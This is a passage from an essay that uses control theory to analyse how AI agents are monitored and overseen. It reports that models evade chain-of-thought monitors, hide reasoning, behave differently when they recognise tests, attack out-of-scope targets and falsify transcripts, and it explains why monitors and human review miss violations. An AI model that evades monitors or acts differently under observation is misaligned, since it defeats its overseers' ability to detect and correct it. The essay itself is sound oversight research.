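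Chains of thought are easier to read than activations and can contain an explicit plan. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) points out that how much a monitor learns from them depends on the monitor as well as the text. It cites a benchmark on which a planted clue was harder to detect when it mainly affected the final answer than when it shaped the intermediate steps.

Some newer models do part of their reasoning in activations instead of text. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) tested whether a monitor could tell if such a model had relied on a hint. Training the monitor on text translations of the hidden steps let it catch up with a probe on mathematics, but not on question answering.

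### Less to read in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reported that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to write down incriminating information and better able to control what its chain of thought contained. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit alignment that go beyond the chain of thought.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which monitors answered questions about what a model had done, such as whether a planted hint had influenced it. One monitor saw only the chain of thought, another saw only the actions and outputs, and a third saw everything. Astra was harder to judge than Sol from its chain of thought at most lengths, and harder to judge from everything together. It was easier to judge from its actions and outputs alone, partly because some of its final answers acknowledged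 the hint more openly, though OpenAI attributes part of the gain to flaws in the tests.

Most of the decline came from short or empty chains of thought. The gap narrowed for longer chains, but in one set of health questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning gave a justification that appeared independent of that opinion. A monitor that reads such a justification misses the cause of the answer even though it has plenty of text to read.

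OpenAI also directly tested how well models can control their written reasoning by instructing them to write it in unusual ways, such as without certain words. For chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. When instructed to evade monitoring, Astra sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign that it could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so tasks that need long written reasoning should remain easier to monitor. However, Astra can do more without written reasoning than earlier models could, so fewer tasks need it.

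In the observer equation, the output y now carries less information about the state x, and a better choice of L can't restore it. The cause is unclear. Fortune (2026) reported safety experts' alarm about Astra's looped Transformer, a design that passes activations through the same layers repeatedly. They mainly feared that other companies would take the technique further, until no reasoning remained legible. OpenAI is "quite confident" that the design did not cause the increase in control, which grew during reinforcement learning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) cites Astra as an example of monitorability weakening across frontier systems, but one model is weak evidence for a trend across companies.

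A weaker sensor also makes an apparent improvement harder to measure. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra and Sol, and a monitor judging misbehaviour from the chain of thought flagged 34 serious cases for Astra and 73 for Sol. If the monitor had caught 80% of Sol's cases but only 37% of Astra's, each model would have had about 90. That would be a very large drop in detection, and Astra also did better on a test that scored compliance with planted instructions, following none of them while Sol followed them in 52% of runs. The improvement is therefore probably real, but estimating its size requires the monitor's error rate for each model as well as the number of flags.

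### The separation principle

Engineers routinely design the part that estimates a state and the part that acts on the estimate as two separate jobs. Suppose the controller applies u = −K·x̂, as if the estimate were the true state. Because x̂ = x − e, the whole loop follows

x(t+1) = (A − BK)·x(t) + BK·e(t)

e(t+1) = (A − LC)·e(t)

The second equation contains neither x nor K. In a one-room system with A = B = C = 1 and L = 0.5, an initial estimation error of 8 falls to 4, 2 and 1 for any K. One engineer can therefore choose L to make the estimate converge while another chooses K to make the room settle, and the combined loop is stable if both succeed.

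*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* gives the stronger form of the separation principle, which applies when the dynamics are linear, the noise is Gaussian and the cost is quadratic (it grows with the squares of the deviations and the control effort). The best possible controller then combines a Kalman filter with the controller that would be best if the state were fully visible.

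The derivation assumes that the observer has the correct A, B and C and receives every input u, and that A, B and C stay the same whether or not anyone is watching the system. A room meets this last condition because it cools the same way with or without a thermometer.

An agent may violate the observer's assumptions about how its hidden state affects its output. Suppose an agent breaks rules in 10 of every 1,000 tasks, and the monitor's model assumes that every violation shows up in the transcript. If the agent behaves under monitoring in a way that leaves only 40% of violations visible, the monitor detects 4, and the observer's estimate x̂ settles at 4. The predicted output then matches the actual output, so the residual and the correction term are both zero even though the estimate is too low by 6. If punishing the reported violations reduces the visible share further, the estimation error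 also depends on the controller, and the observer and controller can no longer be designed separately.

Some agents in the Hugging Face incident did something similar when they tried to falsify the transcripts that they expected a scorer to read.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it believes are real and in none of those it believes are tests. If it recognises half of the tests, evaluators measure a misbehaviour rate of 5%. If it recognises 95% of them, they measure 0.5%. In both cases the rate in real use is 10%, provided the model never mistakes real use for a test.

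Apollo Research, an outside evaluator whose results appear in the Astra system card, found that Astra expressed such awareness in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%. Given this level of awareness and only three days of testing, Apollo did not consider low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

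Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra attacked simulated targets outside its permitted scope, and it often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be fake. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly believes are fake, the tests overstate its danger in real use. The institute could not yet tell how much this belief influenced the attacks. It also noted that other companies' models had acted outside their scope after wrongly calling parts of a real environment simulated, so the belief is a poor safeguard.

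OpenAI tried to remove the effect from its replayed coding tasks. Astra's reasoning expressed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model expressed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Excluding these tasks helps, but a model may recognise a test without saying so in its chain of thought. A model may also appear less aware simply because it writes less there.

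### Training on the monitor's output

Training creates a feedback path that the separation principle leaves out. Suppose a monitor catches 90 of the 100 training runs that involve cheating, and the developer penalises those 90. If training removes exactly the kinds of cheating that the monitor recognises, ten cheating runs remain and the monitor catches none of them. Its detection rate has dropped from 90% to zero, yet the number of alarms has fallen just as it would have if all cheating had stopped.

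Real training is less selective than this, but researchers have studied the risk. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* cites Baker and colleagues on the risk that such penalties promote obfuscation, and Skaf and colleagues, who showed that language models can learn to encode their reasoning when training directly supervises it. Avoiding such penalties may not be enough. OpenAI says it is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra's chain of thought, but the model's control over its chain of thought still rose during training.

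Designing the estimator and the policy together can also help. *Training Observable Control Policies to Expose Agent State Through Actions* (2026) included a Kalman-type filter in the training of a simulated agent, with the agent's actions as the filter's only input. Earlier versions had worked poorly with some policies, so the researchers rewarded the policy both for doing its task and for choosing actions that moved the filter's estimate towards the true state.

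The reward in that experiment depended on whether the estimate was right. A penalty for every alarm applies whether or not the estimate is right, so a policy can avoid it by making the estimate wrong. The researchers could reward accuracy because their simulation supplied the true state. Developers have no such record of a language model's goal, although they can approximate one in narrow cases by planting a hint or a forbidden task and checking whether the monitor reports it correctly.

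### Monitors that can stop an agent in time

Because of these failures, two monitors that read the same record can miss the same violations. Two monitors that each miss 20% of violations would together miss only 4% if their misses were independent. But if both read the chain of thought, and it is empty in 15% of violations, they would together miss at least 15%. Replacing one with a monitor that reads a log of file changes or network traffic would help more than improving either. The log is most useful if the agent can't edit it and the developer doesn't train on it.

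The operator also needs error rates for each monitor, measured on planted violations. Because serious misbehaviour is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most alarms are false. If one task in 1,000 involves a violation, a monitor that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary tasks will raise 1,089 alarms in 100,000 tasks. Only 90 of them, about 8%, are real, and a human overseer may not have time to read them all. Astra's results are a reason to remeasure these rates for every new model, since a monitor that worked on Sol may miss more violations on its successor. The planted cases also need to resemble ordinary work closely enough that the model doesn't treat them as tests.

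A detector may be accurate eventually but still too slow. Suppose a warning sign appears in 30% of a misbehaving agent's steps and 10% of an ordinary agent's, independently at each step. If one run in 1,000 is bad, it takes about 45 steps of a bad run, on average, before the evidence makes the run as likely to be bad as not. With a sign that appears in 80% of bad steps and 5% of ordinary ones, it takes about four. The operator could raise an alarm sooner by accepting more false alarms. A larger L makes the same trade-off in the example of the room with the noisy thermometer.

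Responding takes time too. OpenAI's internal monitoring system alerts people who can stop a workload. If an agent acts every ten seconds and the person on call needs five minutes to respond, the agent will take thirty more actions before it is stopped. Such a delay also lowers the maximum gain at which a correcting loop stays stable. The delay may be acceptable for an edit under version control, which someone can undo, but it isn't for deleting a backup or publishing a password, so the scaffold should hold those actions until the monitor has finished checking them.

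## Ashby's law of requisite variety and the good regulator theorem

Detecting a fault in time helps only if some available response corrects it. For example, a scaffold that can only retry a failed command can do nothing about a missing file. Ashby's law of requisite variety sets a minimum on the number of distinct responses a regulator needs, and this minimum follows from counting alone.

### A game between disturbance and regulator

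Ashby introduces the law as a game between two players, D for disturbance and R for regulator, who can both see a table. D chooses a row, then R, who knows D's choice, chooses a column. The entry where the row and column meet is the outcome, and R wins if it is the one R wanted.

In one of Ashby's exercises, a butler expects one of three guests but doesn't know which. Mr A accepts sherry or wine, Mrs B accepts gin or brandy, and Mr C accepts red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds only whisky, gin and sherry.

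| Guest | Whisky | Gin | Sherry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mr A | refuses | refuses | accepts |
| Mrs B | refuses | accepts | refuses |
| Mr C | refuses | refuses | accepts |

The butler can please any of the three guests with two drinks, because sherry suits both men. The whisky gives him another response but never helps him.

Two responses are enough for three guests because "accepts" appears twice in the sherry column. To get a general law, Ashby excludes tables like this one by requiring that no outcome appear more than once in any column. If R then always gives the same response, every disturbance leads to a different outcome.

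### Nine disturbances and three responses

Suppose there are r disturbances and c responses. Any given outcome appears at most once in each column, so R can obtain it in at most c of the rows. If R's strategy leads to n different outcomes, those outcomes cover at most n × c rows. They have to cover all r rows, so n × c ≥ r, and therefore

n ≥ r/c

Ashby's example has nine disturbances and three responses, α, β and γ. The letters in the table are outcomes, and the last column gives a strategy that produces as few different outcomes as possible.

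| D's move | α | β | γ | Outcome R should choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | f | f | k | k |
| 2 | k | e | f | k |
| 3 | m | k | a | k |
| 4 | b | b | b | b |
| 5 | c | q | c | c |
| 6 | h | h | m | h |
| 7 | j | d | d | j |
| 8 | a | p | j | j |
| 9 | l | n | h | h |

By the law, R can't reduce the number of outcomes below 9/3 = 3. In this table R can't get below five, because no two of rows 1, 4, 5, 7 and 9 share an outcome, so those rows always produce five different ones. R could reach the minimum of three only in a table where three outcomes each appeared once in every column and together covered all nine rows.

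Ashby usually measures variety as a logarithm. If V_D, V_R and V_O are the base-2 logarithms of the numbers of disturbances, responses and outcomes, the law becomes

V_O ≥ V_D − V_R

Here V_D is 3.17 bits and V_R is 1.58 bits, so V_O is at least 1.58 bits, which again means three outcomes. Doubling the number of responses lowers this minimum by one bit.

Ashby points out that no new machine could overturn the law of requisite variety, because it concerns only which arrangements of a table are possible. Experiments can show a particular system's table. Shalizi, in his notebook entry *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, calls the law a very simple theorem with profound consequences.

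### Responses and information

Ashby also proves a version for disturbances that keep arriving with different probabilities. Let H(D) be the entropy of the disturbance, which is the average uncertainty, in bits, about which one will occur. H(D|R) is the uncertainty about the disturbance that remains once R's response is known, and E is the outcome. In place of the rule against repeats, Ashby assumes that H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R), which means that for a known response the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. Knowing the response can't increase the average uncertainty about the outcome, so

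H(E) ≥ H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R) = H(D) − I(D;R)

The last term, I(D;R), is the mutual information, the number of bits that R's response carries about the disturbance. With nine equally likely disturbances and three responses, it is at most 1.58 bits. If R chooses its response by rolling a die, the mutual information is zero, and the three responses reduce the uncertainty no more than one response would. In Ashby's terms, R's capacity as a regulator can't exceed its capacity as a communication channel.

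Ashby applies the law to a ship. The bridge can signal one of nine speeds every five seconds and set the wheel to one of fifty positions every second, for a total of (log₂ 9)/5 + log₂ 50, or about 6.3 bits per second. Since experience shows that this is normally enough control, he treats the figure as an upper limit on the disturbances that threaten the ship.

Entropy is an average, so it can hide rare disasters. If a coding agent's work ends well 99% of the time and in one other way 1% of the time, the entropy of the outcome is only 0.08 bits, whether the other outcome is a slow program or a deleted backup.

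### Acceptable outcomes and buffering

Regulators rarely have to produce one exact outcome. Ashby's thermostat for a water bath succeeds if it keeps the temperature between 36 °C and 37 °C. He calls the set of acceptable outcomes η. If η contains m outcomes and no column has repeats, then by the same counting argument R needs at least r/m responses. With nine disturbances, R needs nine responses if only one outcome is acceptable, but three may be enough if three outcomes are acceptable.

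The surroundings may also absorb some of the variety before R does anything, which is called buffering. A thick wall, for example, makes many different kinds of weather lead to the same indoor temperature. Ashby allows for this by letting each outcome appear up to k times in a column. An outcome can then cover k × c rows, and the law becomes

V_O ≥ V_D − V_R − log₂ k

With nine disturbances, three responses and k = 3, the minimum falls from three outcomes to one.

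In *The Law of Requisite Variety* (Principia Cybernetica Web), Heylighen and Joslyn write the buffering term as K and object to a popular version of the law that omits it and requires a regulator to have at least as much variety as the disturbances. Their counterexample is a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movement, yet still finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment. They conclude that variety can also fall without any action by a regulator, contrary to the slogan that only variety can destroy variety.

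The objection refutes the slogan but not Ashby's theorem, which includes the buffering term. Some of the bacterium's success may also come from repetition. A bacterium that chooses between two actions ten times has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences, so any comparison of responses with disturbances has to count both over the same period.

### What the law does not compare

Writers often compare the regulator with the wrong thing. The Principia Cybernetica Web's dictionary entry *Law of Requisite Variety* gives two conflicting definitions. In Umpleby's, the regulator needs at least as much variety as the system it regulates. In Krippendorff's, which is much closer to Ashby's, it needs at least as much variety as the disturbances that enter the system through its inputs. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (Gershenson, 2014) follows Umpleby's definition and then, following Bar-Yam,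 replaces variety with complexity, so that a controller must be at least as complex as what it controls. The version that Wang and colleagues apply to agents compares the agent with its whole environment.

A thermostat is a counterexample to all of these, because it has only two responses while a house has an enormous number of states. Moving a chair changes the state of the house but not its temperature, so the thermostat doesn't need a response to it. The disturbances that matter make the room either too cold or too warm, and the thermostat has a response for each.

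The number of responses needed also depends on which outcomes are acceptable. Suppose a scaffold restores the last saved version of a project whenever the coding agent's edit makes a test fail. This one response undoes a thousand bad edits, although the scaffold is far simpler than the model that wrote them. It is enough if the user only wants the project to stay intact, but if the user wants a bug repaired, the restored version isn't acceptable and the scaffold needs other responses.

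Ashby's law doesn't require a regulator to be as intelligent as what it regulates. Regulation requires having enough responses, but the law doesn't measure how hard it is to find the right one. For example, a beginner and a grandmaster in the same chess position have the same legal moves, and so the same variety of responses, but the beginner lacks a good rule for choosing among them.

### Regulators that learn only from errors

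In the game, R knows D's move before choosing a response, but a thermostat has to wait for an error. Ashby proves that if R must wait for the outcome, it can't reduce the variety of outcomes in the game at all. He adds that such a regulator can never be perfect, because the better it holds the outcome constant, the less information it receives about the disturbances.

In practice, such a regulator can still work well if deviations come in degrees. A small drop in temperature does little harm, and it gives the thermostat the information it needs to prevent a large one. Even the integral controller described earlier reaches zero error only after errors have occurred.

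### The data-rate theorem

For an unstable linear system, the data-rate theorem gives the amount of information that has to reach the controller at every step. Take a stick balanced on a moving cart, and suppose that its tilt doubles at each step unless the cart corrects it:

x(t+1) = 2·x(t) + z(t) − u(t)

Here x is the tilt in degrees, u is the correction, and z is a disturbance of at most 1 degree in either direction. The controller gets information about the stick only from a sensor, which sends it one of M possible messages at each step.

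Suppose the controller knows the tilt to within C degrees either way. The sensor divides this range into M equal parts and reports which part contains the tilt, so the uncertainty falls to C/M. Then the tilt doubles, and so does the uncertainty, and the disturbance adds up to 1 degree:

C(t+1) = (2/M)·C(t) + 1

The controller can cancel the part of the tilt it knows about, but not the uncertainty. Starting from C = 4, the uncertainty develops like this:

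| Messages M | Bits per step | C over the first four steps | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9, 19, 39, 79 | more than doubles each step |
| 2 | 1 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | grows by 1 each step |
| 3 | 1.58 | 3.67, 3.44, 3.30, 3.20 | settles at 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 3, 2.5, 2.25, 2.13 | settles at 2 |

One bit per step exactly cancels the doubling but leaves nothing to deal with the disturbance. The channel therefore has to carry more than one bit per step. In general, a linear system may have several growth factors λᵢ, the eigenvalues of its matrix, and the rate must satisfy

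rate > sum of log₂|λᵢ| over all growth factors with |λᵢ| > 1

A system with growth factors 2, 4 and 0.5 needs more than 1 + 2 = 3 bits per step. The factor 0.5 adds nothing because deviations in that direction shrink on their own. The literature review in *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits several groups with proving the formula under different assumptions. A better controller can't lower the minimum, because the minimum depends only on the product of the uncontrolled system's unstable factors (*Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties*, 2014).

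If the sensor has the same number of messages at every step, that number has to be whole. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) considers disturbances that are usually small but can occasionally be of any size. It proves that ⌊a⌋ + 1 messages are necessary and sufficient for a system with growth factor a, where ⌊a⌋ is a rounded down. A state that doubles therefore needs three messages. If the number of messages can vary, the average can be closer to one bit. For example, with two messages on nine steps out of ten and four on the tenth, the sensor sends an average of 1.1 bits per step. The uncertainty then stays below 20 degrees, which is much worse than 3 degrees.

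For growth factors below 2, one bit per step is enough. When disturbances have a known limit, the sensor only needs to report which way the stick leans. To handle an occasional large push, Kostina and colleagues use some of the bits to report whether the tilt is still within the expected range. If it isn't, the controller stops correcting and tests wider and wider ranges until it finds one that contains the tilt.

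A channel that garbles some messages must meet a stricter condition. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* compares the sum of logarithms with "anytime capacity", which measures how much a channel can carry when the receiver's errors about older messages must disappear quickly enough.

In Ashby's game, all the variety comes from the disturbances, D. An unstable system also generates variety itself, because two tilts of a balanced stick that are too close for the sensor to tell apart will be twice as far apart one step later, and eventually they will need different corrections. Slowing this growth, for instance by using a longer stick, which falls more slowly, reduces the rate at which the controller needs information. A wider channel also helps, by increasing the rate at which the controller can receive it.

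The theorem doesn't give a figure for a coding agent. For linear systems, similar methods work for staying near a point, staying within a region and recovering from any state, but *Invariance Properties* treats these as fundamentally different problems for nonlinear systems. An engineer would also have to define the agent's deviation as a number and show that it grows by a roughly constant factor.

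### What the good regulator theorem proves

Ashby's law concerns how many responses a regulator has and how much information they carry. Conant and Ashby (1970) went further in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, arguing that a regulator has to be a model of the system it regulates. They concluded that designers must now build a model, and that the brain, so far as it succeeds as an efficient regulator, must form models of its environment.

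Conant and Ashby's proof starts from a system S whose states occur with fixed probabilities. The regulator R gives each response with a probability that depends on the state, and the state and response together determine the outcome Z. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy H(Z) as small as possible. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator maps each state of S to exactly one response.

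Suppose that half of all days are cold and half are warm. On a warm day, the room is at 20 °C whatever the regulator does. On a cold day, it reaches 20 °C with the heater on and stays at 10 °C with it off. If the regulator decides by coin toss whether to turn the heater on each cold day, the room is at 20 °C on 75% of days and at 10 °C on 25%, and the entropy of the temperature is 0.81 bits. If the regulator turns the heater on every cold day, the entropy is zero.

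The general argument works the same way. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes gave two responses to the same state, and they led to different outcomes. Shifting some probability from the less common outcome to the more common one would lower the entropy H(Z), so the regulator wasn't optimal. All of an optimal regulator's responses to a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. Dropping all but one of them leaves H(Z) unchanged and makes the regulator a mapping from states to responses.

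This is a good reason for a regulator not to act at random, but it is a much weaker claim than the title. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some optimal regulators aren't models, though they call these unnecessarily complex. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, calls their title and summary perhaps the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. He has two main objections.

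One objection to the good regulator theorem is that it defines "model" very broadly. A regulator that copies the system's state counts as a model, and so does one that always gives the same response, since that is also a mapping from states to responses. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, similarly argues that the definition covers systems that use no internal model, so the theorem is no evidence that an agent needs one.

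Wentworth also objects that the proof lets the regulator's response depend directly on the system's state, as if the regulator could observe it perfectly and had no need to reconstruct it.

Low entropy also doesn't mean good outcomes. In the comments on *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, a reader imagines a town whose streets tend to fill with garbage. A regulator who works hard gets clean streets on 70% of days, so the entropy is 0.88 bits. A regulator who does nothing gets dirty streets every day, so the entropy is zero and doing nothing counts as optimal. Another reader replies that "good regulator" in the paper only means one that keeps outcomes regular. Conant and Ashby define success that way, but they first describe regulation as keeping events within a set of good ones, and their conclusions about brains and airports depend on that ordinary meaning of "good".

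### When a regulator has to store a model

Wentworth repairs the theorem by first giving the regulator an input X, such as a set of sensor readings, instead of the state. He then replaces minimum entropy with maximum expected utility, which removes the garbage problem. He also allows the state to remain uncertain given X. The simplest optimal regulator then chooses its response as a function of P(S|X), the probability of each state given the readings. A later post, *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, extends this work to regulators with imperfect knowledge and noise.

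Even so, this shows only that the regulator behaves as if it had calculated those probabilities. To show that it has to store them, Wentworth adds a memory M and a second input Y. The regulator receives X, saves something in M, and then chooses its response from M and Y alone. He proves that M must contain exactly the information in P(S|X), in some encoding, under four conditions:

- The regulator's decisions are optimal.
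- Information arrives in two stages, so the regulator has to keep some of it until it decides.
- The regulator stores as little information as it can without making worse decisions.
- For any two different sets of probabilities, some value of Y makes the best response different.

The result depends mostly on the last condition. Suppose a mechanic inspects a machine and writes a note about whether part A is faulty, and a colleague later uses the note to decide whether to replace the part. Replacing a faulty part saves £100. If a new part always costs £50, the colleague should replace part A whenever the probability of a fault is above 50%. The note therefore only has to read "replace" or "leave", and it can be the same for probabilities of 60% and 90%.

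Now suppose the price varies and the colleague learns it only on the day of the repair. At £75, the colleague should replace the part if the probability is 90% but not if it is 60%, so the note has to distinguish the two. If any price is possible, the note has to include the probability itself. The note is then a model in a useful sense, because it contains exactly what could be learned about the machine from the readings.

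A coding agent's compacted context resembles the note, since it has to serve requests that nobody has made yet. But the theorem applies only to perfect decisions and the smallest sufficient memory, and a language model guarantees neither. The theorem also concerns only which information M holds and doesn't show that M has parts corresponding to those of the machine.

### Thermostats and doorstops with beliefs

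*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) keeps the original claim that every good regulator has a model, but changes what it means to have one. It also replaces minimum entropy with a set of good states chosen by an observer. An agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set of joint agent-environment states, all of them good, that the agent and environment never leave once inside.

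The earlier thermostat switches on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C. If the room warms by 1 °C per step while the thermostat is on and cools by 1 °C per step while it is off, the thermostat and room cycle through four states: on at 19 °C, on at 20 °C, off at 21 °C and off at 20 °C. If every temperature from 19 °C to 21 °C is good, these four states meet the definition.

An observer can now attribute beliefs to the thermostat. Whenever it is on, the room is at 19 or 20 °C, so the observer takes "on" to mean "the room is at 19 or 20". Likewise, "off" means "the room is at 20 or 21". These beliefs also change consistently. They may be less precise than the latest reading, but they never rule out the true temperature. For example, if the thermostat is on, the next temperature must be 20 or 21 °C. A reading of 21 turns it off, so the new belief is "20 or 21". A reading of 20 leaves it on, so the belief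 remains "19 or 20".

Virgo and colleagues prove that every good regulator has such an interpretation, even if it can't fully observe its environment. Conversely, an agent is a good regulator if it has consistent beliefs of this kind and its goal is met in every state it considers possible. The proof covers only deterministic systems, and they write that extending it to random ones is not obvious. The current theorem therefore doesn't cover a language model that samples its actions.

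Because the theorem covers every regulator, some of the models are trivial. A doorstop keeps a door open and so counts as a good regulator, but it has only one state. Under the theorem, it therefore has a single, unchanging belief that the door is somewhere in the acceptable set. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs depend on each new clue. Unlike Conant and Ashby, they don't conclude that a designer has to begin by building a model.

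An agent's success at a task is weak evidence that it has a model of how its environment works. A coding agent that keeps a project's tests passing might be tracking how the parts of the program depend on each other, or it might be applying one routine that happens to work on that project. To tell which, an experimenter could change a dependency that such a routine would ignore and check whether the agent's notes and later edits reflect the change.

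## Requisite variety and human overseers

A coding agent with shell access can do damage in many ways, while the person supervising it may only be able to approve or reject each command. Ashby's law rules out keeping the agent under control this way only under a condition that many real oversight arrangements don't meet.

### The argument and its premises

The argument needs three premises:

1. An agent can create a large number of distinguishable hazardous situations.
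2. Its overseer has few responses and limited attention.
3. No response leads to the same outcome in two different situations.

Some hazardous situations will therefore end badly whatever the overseer does. Suppose there are 1,000 hazardous situations, and the overseer can approve a command, reject it, edit it or end the session. By Ashby's counting argument, the overseer can then reach any given outcome in at most four situations. If ten outcomes are acceptable, the overseer can reach one of them in at most 40 of the 1,000 situations, however careful the overseer is.

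The first premise is plausible for an agent with broad access, but the number of situations depends on how one counts them. An agent that might delete any of a thousand folders creates a thousand situations, yet the right response to all of them may be to reject the command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated reviewer for the company's coding agent. The reviewer has just over twenty default rules for what to block, covering actions that destroy or leak data, weaken security, cross trust boundaries or bypass review. Counting commands can also give too low a number, because the same command can need different responses in different contexts. In an example from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), sending code to a team's private repository is routine, but sending the same code to a public one leaks it.

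The second premise is false if it refers to what the overseer could do, since most interfaces let her type any instruction. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes intrinsic variety, which is what a system can do, from effective variety, which is what it will do. Its example is a heating system that could warm a room in any weather but has been configured never to run at full power. Similarly, a tired reviewer who clicks "approve" every time has an enormous intrinsic variety but an effective variety of one response.

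Chin and colleagues hold that Ashby's law concerns effective variety. That fits the information version of the law, because the response of a reviewer who approves everything carries no information about the command. The counting version limits even a reviewer who uses all her responses perfectly.

In their account, variety also extends over time. A thermostat that reads the temperature once a year is useless however many heat settings it controls. A guard who passes a door every three minutes leaves an intruder two and a half minutes to force it. An agent that acts every six seconds could take 25 actions in that time. A thousand small requests can also overwhelm an office that could easily answer any one of them.

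Chin and colleagues use the term "variety" very loosely when they say that a heater too weak for a blizzard lacks it. A weak heater with a hundred settings has more responses than a strong one with two, but it still leaves the room cold. Ashby's law gives a minimum number of responses, and a regulator can exceed that minimum and still have none that work.

They also describe a predictable failure of oversight, in which a person overseeing an assembly process too complex for her can't decide what to do, and so does nothing. When the process is an agent's work, the harm depends on what the agent does by default. If it waits for approval, her indecision only delays the work, but if it continues without approval, she is no longer overseeing it.

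### Audits of agent fleets

Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, applies the law of requisite variety to companies that check their agents by occasional audit. An audit happens once, while an agent that chooses its path as it runs keeps producing new behaviour. He therefore considers an audit "in the wrong class" as the only form of oversight for a fleet of agents. He calls this an application of the law, not an information-theoretic proof, and doesn't count disturbances or responses. The conclusion is fairly clear even without the law, since an audit in March can't stop an agent from deleting a backup in April. An audit can still reveal that the agents have had too many permissions since January, so it is useful alongside other oversight.

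Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, cite the same point about audits but claim much more. They write that unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially", because the variety of agents' behaviour grows with the number of agents and tools, while a person's variety is fixed. Their condition for adequate oversight is

H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O)

where H(A) is the entropy of the agents' behaviour and H(O) is the variety of the oversight system. But the right-hand side is the mutual information between the two, which can never exceed H(O), so every overseer meets this condition. Take the reviewer who approves everything. Her H(O) is zero, and because her approval reveals nothing about the action, H(A|O) equals H(A) and the right-hand side is zero too. A condition that she satisfies can't show that human oversight fails.

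Telukunta and colleagues also give a condition that an overseer could fail to meet:

V_human × G ≥ V_agents

Here G is the factor by which tools such as triage and summaries multiply the overseer's variety. With four responses and 1,000 situations, G would have to be at least 250. This version doesn't account for the main weakness of the whole argument, which is that one response may be right in many situations.

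### The stop button

A stop button has only two settings, but it can deal with any number of hazards if stopping always leads to the same safe outcome.

| Command that the agent proposes | If the overseer approves | If the overseer stops the agent |
|---|---|---|
| delete the backups | no backups | project unchanged |
| publish a password | the password is public | project unchanged |
| overwrite a colleague's file | her work is lost | project unchanged |

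With 1,000 such rows, "project unchanged" would appear 1,000 times in the last column, which violates the third premise. Ashby's version with buffering allows repeats and gives a minimum variety of log₂ 1,000 − log₂ 2 − log₂ 1,000 = −1 bit. A negative minimum imposes no constraint, and the overseer doesn't need to know which hazard she is dealing with.

This refutes the claim that a shortage of responses always makes oversight impossible. It helps a particular overseer only if stopping has the same acceptable result in every row, and there are three common reasons why it might not.

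Stopping may come too late, because the agent keeps acting until a person notices trouble and presses the button. The outcome then depends on what the agent did in the meantime, so the entries in the last column differ and the law applies again. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) raises a related problem with automatic switches: someone has to anticipate the triggering event and specify it in advance.

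Stopping may also cause problems. An agent that stops halfway through converting a database may leave half of the records in the old format. Even a clean stop ends useful work, and a reviewer who rejects every command never gets her software repaired. She therefore has to tell dangerous commands from safe ones, and her responses must carry that information. If 1% of commands are dangerous, sorting them perfectly takes only 0.08 bits per command on average. A choice between two buttons can carry up to one bit, so two buttons are enough if she knows which commands are dangerous.

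Finally, some effects are irreversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify almost a million actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. About 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, 600 actions would include about five irreversible ones. The true share could be different, because Claude saw only the individual actions and their immediate context.

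A person can check each of the five actions before it runs if something reliably identifies them. If the scaffold holds those actions until she decides, rejecting any of them leaves the project unchanged, and the stop button works as it does in the table.

### Six hundred actions an hour

A human overseer is limited more by attention than by the number of responses the interface offers. If an agent proposes 600 actions an hour and a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each, she can review only 120 an hour, or a fifth of them.

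If the agent waits for every decision, an hour of its work takes five hours. If it doesn't wait, the queue grows by 480 actions an hour, and the reviewer reaches the last action of the first hour four hours after the agent took it. She could keep up by spending only six seconds on each action, but she would probably notice less. If she instead reviewed a random fifth of the actions, she would never see about 80% of the dangerous ones.

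Five reviewers could just keep up with a steady flow. Agents tend to act in bursts, so a real team would need spare capacity to prevent a queue. Ten such agents would therefore need more than fifty reviewers. Telukunta and colleagues describe a "zero-touch deployment paradox" in which the easier a company makes it to launch agents, the sooner their number outgrows its capacity for oversight.

### How people respond to agents in practice

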